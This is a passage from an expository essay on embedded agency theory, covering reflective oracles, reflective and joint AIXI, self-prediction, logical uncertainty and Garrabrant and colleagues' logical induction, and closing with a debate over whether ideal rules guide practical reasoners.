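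Thompson sampling explores randomly enough to avoid the trap. If all the agents use it, then in any computable game, even one they don't know, the probability that each is playing within ε of its best response tends to 1. The agents might still be wrong about situations that never come up.

Demski and Garrabrant called reflective oracles a very general solution to the grain of truth problem, but the proof was incomplete at the time. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024), the 2016 paper focused on Thompson sampling in unknown games and didn't fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem about Bayesian players in a known repeated game. (Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers.) The newer paper fills the gap with a mixture strategy that is in the class and gives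 every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any strategy in the class gives it. Players who expect their opponents to play this mixture, and respond optimally, eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

The result is surprising because these players learn to randomize where the equilibrium requires it, even though a Bayesian always has a best strategy that doesn't randomize. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the deterministic strategies may be missing from the class.

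### Predicting one's own actions

The agents in these theorems have beliefs about other agents like themselves, but they treat their own actions as inputs to the world. A more thoroughly embedded agent would also predict its own actions, treating them as products of the same laws that govern everything else. The most direct way to build one is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole stream of alternating actions and percepts (a percept is an observation with its reward). Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI.

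They show that this prior can fail to learn a simple environment in which each percept copies the action just before it. For some sequences of actions, the probability it gives the correct percept keeps falling below some fixed number less than 1. Ordinary AIXI can learn the rule, because "the percept copies the action" is a complete hypothesis when the actions are inputs. In the joint prior, a hypothesis also has to generate the actions, and no program generates these actions, which an adversary chooses by looking at the prior's predictions.

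Part of the problem is that the probabilities Solomonoff's prior gives to the next bit being 0 or 1 can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. If you rescale them to add up to 1 at each step, the prior learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Nobody knows whether this also works for environments with randomness, and Wyeth and Hutter think it probably doesn't.

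Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never choose a sequence that causes this failure. But its choices don't come from its own prior, so Wyeth and Hutter have no useful guarantees about them and assume the worst. Reflective AIXI, which Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor proposed in 2015, doesn't have this mismatch. It is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so it can have true hypotheses about its own actions.

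Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows that a reflective predictor learns the copying rule even if an adversary chooses the actions. The predictor's class of hypotheses includes the predictor itself and anything that a program can compute from its forecasts. The class therefore includes a hypothesis that makes the same forecasts for actions but follows the copying rule for percepts. This hypothesis can out-predict the predictor by at most some fixed number of bits, say 50, and the whole difference comes from the percepts. Each time the predictor gives the correct percept a probability of 1/2 or less, it falls at least one more bit behind, so this can happen at most 50 times.

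This argument doesn't work for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because its forecasts are too hard to compute for the rival to be in the class. With the oracle, the argument also covers rules that give only a probability for the next bit, or a range of probabilities.

Kusum's results recover some of what a learner loses without realizability. The predictor can learn a rule about one part of the world without having a hypothesis that explains the rest. It is also calibrated on every sequence. If rounds keep coming in which it gives a 1 a probability between 70% and 80%, the share of 1s in those rounds ends up in that range or as close to it as you like. Forecasts near the edges of the range count for less in this share. The learner that had only two hypotheses about a fair coin, both wrong, was not calibrated in this sense.

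Self-prediction can also change what an agent decides to do. Meulemans and colleagues study agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent. If such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, its own choice is evidence about the copy's. It expects the copy to cooperate if it does, so it cooperates. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents use causal decision theory and would defect.

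Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents, if they have a grain of truth, converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", where each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its behaviour is correlated with everyone else's. To provide the grain of truth, they construct the Reflective Universal Inductor, an alternative to the reflective oracle that can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same inductor. Their theorem describes how such agents eventually behave, but it can't settle whether cooperating with a copy is rational, which evidential and causal decision theorists have long disputed.

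### What reflective oracles leave unsolved

A reflective oracle answers immediately, no matter how long the programs it is asked about would take to run. *Embedded Agency* therefore counts unlimited processing power among the main limitations of reflective agents. Like AIXI, they know all the consequences of their beliefs. Limit computability doesn't help an agent with a deadline, because the agent can't tell when an approximate answer has become good enough. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation, though they consider reflective AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness. They add that this limitation makes it unclear how such an agent would treat self-improvement.

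The oracle also has to exist in the agent's world. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that a machine with access to the same oracle as the agent can compute the laws of physics. A reflective agent can consider a world with ordinary computable physics, but that world couldn't contain the agent, because no ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly.

Demski and Garrabrant offer reflective oracles as an answer to the grain of truth problem, and introduce naturalized induction separately. The oracle doesn't give an agent its location in the physical world. Fallenstein and colleagues give their agent a function that returns what would happen for each possible action. They imagine a robot in a grid world that works out what would follow if its decision-making component's output signal were a 0 or a 1. Someone has to tell the robot which cells carry that signal. The environments of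 Leike and colleagues still take the agent's actions as input. Some of these environments also run a copy of the agent's program, but the theory doesn't identify the copy as the agent, or imply that the agent would stop receiving percepts if an anvil fell on it.

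## Can an agent learn about a world whose consequences it cannot compute?

*Embedded Agency* argues that an agent can't hold a complete model of a world that contains it, because "an agent can't fit inside its own head". An obvious objection is that programs can contain complete descriptions of themselves. A quine, for example, is a program that prints its own source code. It stores a text with a gap and an instruction to print that text with a copy of the text in the gap, so it doesn't need a second full-sized copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues point out that, by Kleene's recursion theorem, any program can access its own description in this way. Demski and Garrabrant use the same trick when they discuss decision theory, where an agent's code and its universe's code refer to each other.

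A description of the world could be small. A few lines of code determine every digit of pi, and the laws of physics might be similarly compact. One reader of the forum version of "Embedded Agency" doubted that a small agent must lack an exact model of the world.

Demski and Garrabrant concede that Emmy might know the true physics and the exact starting conditions of her universe, but be able to work out only very roughly what follows from them. She would then be certain which universe she was in but still unsure about nearly everything that happens there.

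This concession doesn't help her much with naturalized induction. If Emmy runs her own source code to find out what she will decide, she gets the answer no sooner than she would by deciding. If the code includes the step of running itself, she never gets an answer. A list of physical laws and starting conditions doesn't mention Emmy, so she would have to derive from it whether that universe contains her, where she is in it and what she will see next. So the problem of fitting a big world into a small head becomes a problem of logical uncertainty.

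### Why ordinary updating fails

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate logical uncertainty with a computer whose program you know. You might be unsure of its output because its input depends on a coin toss you didn't see, in which case you have to look at the coin to find out. Or you might know the input but not have had time to work out the answer, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. This second case is logical uncertainty, which you can resolve just by thinking.

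Probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about a question that you could settle by thinking. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, which means that it is logically omniscient. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized this problem by 1950.

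The problem affects ordinary science as well as mathematics. Suppose Emmy has two theories at even odds, and the first gave a 90% probability to the reading she just saw on a detector. If the second gave it 10%, the odds are now 9 to 1 in favour of the first, and if the second gave it 99%, the odds have moved slightly towards the second. But if it would take her a century to calculate what the second theory predicts, she doesn't know how to update. Soares's time-limited inductor avoided such calculations by excluding slow programs, but this also excluded its own world from the hypotheses it could consider.

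If Emmy started with rough probabilities and corrected them whenever she proved something, her probabilities would have to be computable, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable probabilities are fully consistent with arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose that a program could assign probabilities to all sentences of arithmetic, obeying the usual rules and giving every theorem a probability of 1. You could then go through the sentences one by one and add either the sentence or its negation to a collection, choosing one that leaves the whole collection with a probability above zero. At least one of the two always does, and you can find it by calculating both probabilities more and more precisely until one is clearly positive. This procedure would decide every sentence of arithmetic without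 contradicting the axioms, and Gödel showed that no program can do that.

So Emmy's probabilities must conflict with arithmetic somewhere. Demski and Garrabrant explain that her prior then contains no correct hypothesis, and that her beliefs swing wildly as she updates on more and more proofs. She has the same problem as the learner with two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin. A carefully chosen prior can work for a restricted area of mathematics, but that doesn't explain how to reason about unproved claims in general.

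### A market in mathematical sentences

A traditional argument for the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But only a logically omniscient reasoner can avoid every Dutch book, since a bookie can build one from a single logical fact that the reasoner doesn't know. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that their reasoner withstand bookies who work quickly.

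"Logical Induction" describes the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents 75% confidence in the sentence. The reasoner publishes new prices every day, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of established theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain everything that has a proof of at most n characters.

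The bookies are traders, programs that buy and sell shares at the published prices. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to produce its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. *Logical Induction* calculates these gains and losses by valuing the trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent, by the simple rules for "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems listed so far. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices satisfy this criterion is a logical inductor.

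Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. The trader can lose at most what it spends before the theorem prover proves the sentence, and every share it buys afterwards makes a sure profit of 50 cents. The trader therefore exploits the market, so a logical inductor cannot keep the price at 50 cents forever.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents, for a total of $5. If the theorem prover then shows that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if it never shows which one.

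Now take claims of the form "this digit of pi is a 7", for digits so far along that no efficient program can predict them. About 10% of these claims are true. If the market keeps pricing them at 20 cents, a trader who sells a share receives 20 cents and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of about 10 cents a share.

The trader also has to limit its losses, because every sale it makes before the digit is known might cost it 80 cents. Let it start with $1, sell one share for every $10 it has (fractions of a share are allowed), and wait for the theorem prover to settle that sale before making another. It gains 2% when the digit isn't a 7 and loses 8% when it is. Nine gains and one loss multiply its money by 1.02⁹ × 0.92, or about 1.10. It therefore makes around 10% on every ten digits, and can never lose more than its original dollar. Since a logical inductor can't allow this,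 its prices can't stay at 20 cents. At 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying. The only stable price is 10 cents, as long as no efficient trader can pick out digits that are more likely than others to be a 7. (That last condition is an assumption about pi.)

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any theorem prover, a program can satisfy the criterion. This is difficult because the trades depend on the prices, and the prices have to take account of the trades. They therefore require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so that if a trader buys at one price and sells at a higher one, there is a price in between at which it does neither. Each day, their algorithm combines a larger number of traders into one and looks for prices at which this combined trader would buy or sell almost nothing. Randomization solved a similar problem in the construction of reflective oracles.

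### What the prices learn

Many theorems follow from the criterion, and most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the theorem were false. For example, the price of each sentence converges. If the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

The prices are also consistent in the limit. The price of every theorem tends to $1, and the price of every refutable sentence tends to $0. If two sentences can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" tends to the sum of their prices.

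Waiting for proofs would achieve that much. Logical induction is more interesting because the prices can become accurate before the proofs arrive. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though no general proof of this exists. Running the program on input n proves the claim for that n, but takes an enormously long time when n is large. A logical inductor will eventually learn the pattern and price the nth such claim near $1 by day n, however far off the proof is. The same is true of any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down.

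The inductor never becomes certain of the general law, however, because a sentence's limiting price is $1 only if the sentence has a proof. Mercier and colleagues show that any probabilities for arithmetic that are consistent with its theorems and make a reasoner sure of a law once it has confirmed every instance must be 1 for every truth and 0 for every falsehood. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them.

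Logical inductors are calibrated in a qualified sense. Among the sentences they assign a probability of about 80%, if the share that are true settles down, it settles at about 80%. But the share might not settle. For example, the sentences might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with each block all true or all false depending on one unpredictable digit of pi. The right probability for each sentence is 50%, yet after a large block of truths, the vast majority of the sentences assigned 50% so far will have been true. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the share keeps returning to about the assigned probability.

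Kusum compares this with the calibration of a predictor that has a reflective oracle, where the corresponding average error always goes to zero. That predictor sees each outcome before it makes its next forecast, whereas a logical inductor may have to assign probabilities to a billion sentences before it learns whether any of them is true. When feedback comes soon enough, the logical inductor's average error also goes to zero.

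An embedded agent also needs beliefs about itself. A logical inductor learns to accurately price sentences about its own prices. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) consider a sentence designed to make this impossible: "the price of this sentence today is below p". If p = 0.8, any price below 80 cents makes the sentence true, so a trader should buy it, while any price of 80 cents or more makes it false, so a trader should sell.

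They prove that if there is one such sentence for each day, the price converges to p. They compare this to a friend with a brain scanner asking how confident you are in the claim: "At 10 a.m. tomorrow, your confidence in this claim will be below 80%." If you lean towards yes, your confidence should drop, and if you lean towards no, it should rise. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will find. The traders are in the same position, because their orders have to change continuously with the price and so can't react to an arbitrarily small difference.

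Given unlimited computing time, logical inductors can do the job of Solomonoff induction. If the language includes an endless series of yes-or-no symbols that stand for observations and do not appear in the axioms, the limiting prices give every finite sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives it. Solomonoff's own guarantees rest on this property, called dominance.

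### What logical induction leaves out

Nearly all of these results are about the long run, and no program can compute in general how long that is. If a program could tell you how long to wait for any price to get within a given distance of its limit, you could compute the limiting prices by waiting that long. But the limiting prices are consistent with arithmetic, so no program can compute them.

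Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and can't focus its computation on the questions that matter for a decision. They also don't know whether it has sensible beliefs about what would follow from a false statement, which an agent needs when it considers actions it won't take.

The theory also doesn't place the reasoner in a physical world. Someone has to supply the language, the theorem prover and the symbols that stand for observations, and nothing connects those symbols to a camera or an eye. A logical inductor has accurate beliefs about its own prices because a sentence can contain its source code, but it has no way to find the piece of matter that is running that code. It also gets more computing power every day, forever, while Emmy's brain has a fixed size and an anvil can destroy it. So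 Demski and Garrabrant present logical induction as an early attempt at a version of Solomonoff induction that covers mathematical uncertainty, and they bring up naturalized induction afterwards as a separate problem.

Work from 2026 suggests that the gap logical induction was meant to fill still concerns researchers. Mercier and colleagues want probabilities for a language rich enough to express scientific theories. They show that a program can approach such probabilities in the limit, but they consider this useless to finite beings, who can't tell how close the approximation is at any stage. They conclude that they don't know how to define computable probabilities that learn logic. They suggest, among other things, requiring only that a reasoner who has learned A, and has learned that A implies B, can conclude B. They don't discuss logical induction, which looks like a candidate because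 its prices are computable every day and consistent only in the limit. It might not satisfy them, though, since its prices also converge at no known rate.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, proposes using logical induction in games between programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot searches for a limited time and either finds a proof or doesn't. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program could use logical induction to reach some degree of confidence about the opponent before it has a proof. There is no result yet on how well such agents would play.

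### Can an ideal rule guide a practical reasoner?

The objection in the comment that compared Solomonoff induction to consulting every possible chess player also applies to logical induction. The commenter objects to ideal rules that pool many practical strategies, because an agent can only follow one of them. Solomonoff induction pools computable strategies but is itself uncomputable, and logical induction pools strategies that run in polynomial time but is itself allowed to be slower.

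The reader who defended ideals with the example of chess programs added that the more general a problem is, the more its solutions seem to resemble brute-force search, so the best approach might be a limited search over simple strategies, run with a lot of computing power. The commenter allowed that this might be right, but said it didn't answer the argument. The commenter used pi to show that an ideal can't explain which of its approximations are good. Ten terms of one well-known series for pi give 3.04, and ten terms of another give 3.142. Both are truncated versions of pi, so being a truncated version of pi can't be what makes the second one better.

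Another reader gave an example from computer vision. Calculating exactly how a depth camera has moved is very hard, but a method that needs little computation works if you assume that successive scans differ mainly by simple geometric transformations. When the method fails, you can start by checking the assumptions you added to the ideal. The example shows that an ideal can be useful to an engineer. But this ideal specifies the right answer to a question about a camera, while the commenter objected to ideals that pool every method anyone could use.

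The commenter could agree with the theorist in the essay's dialogue that a model doesn't have to run to be useful, and still doubt that this kind of model helps. Garrabrant and colleagues believe it does, because they expect scientists to design reliable systems more easily if they can relate their approximations to an algorithm known to behave well in principle. They don't give an example of a system designed that way.

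Logical induction does somewhat better here than Solomonoff induction. Its criterion is a test that any sequence of prices can pass or fail, and most of the theorems hold for every reasoner that passes, however it arrives at its prices. You can also change the definition of an efficient trader to allow only faster traders. This gives what *Logical Induction* calls a "dumber" inductor, which takes less time to run, so the ideal can be brought closer to what an agent can actually compute.

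That doesn't fully answer the objection. Once the inductor needs little enough computation for Emmy to run it, it is one of the practical strategies available to her. The theorems guarantee that traders weaker than the inductor can't exploit it, but they don't compare it with the other strategies she could run in the same time. Defenders of logical induction would need a result that makes this comparison. Neither side changed its position in the exchange under the essay.
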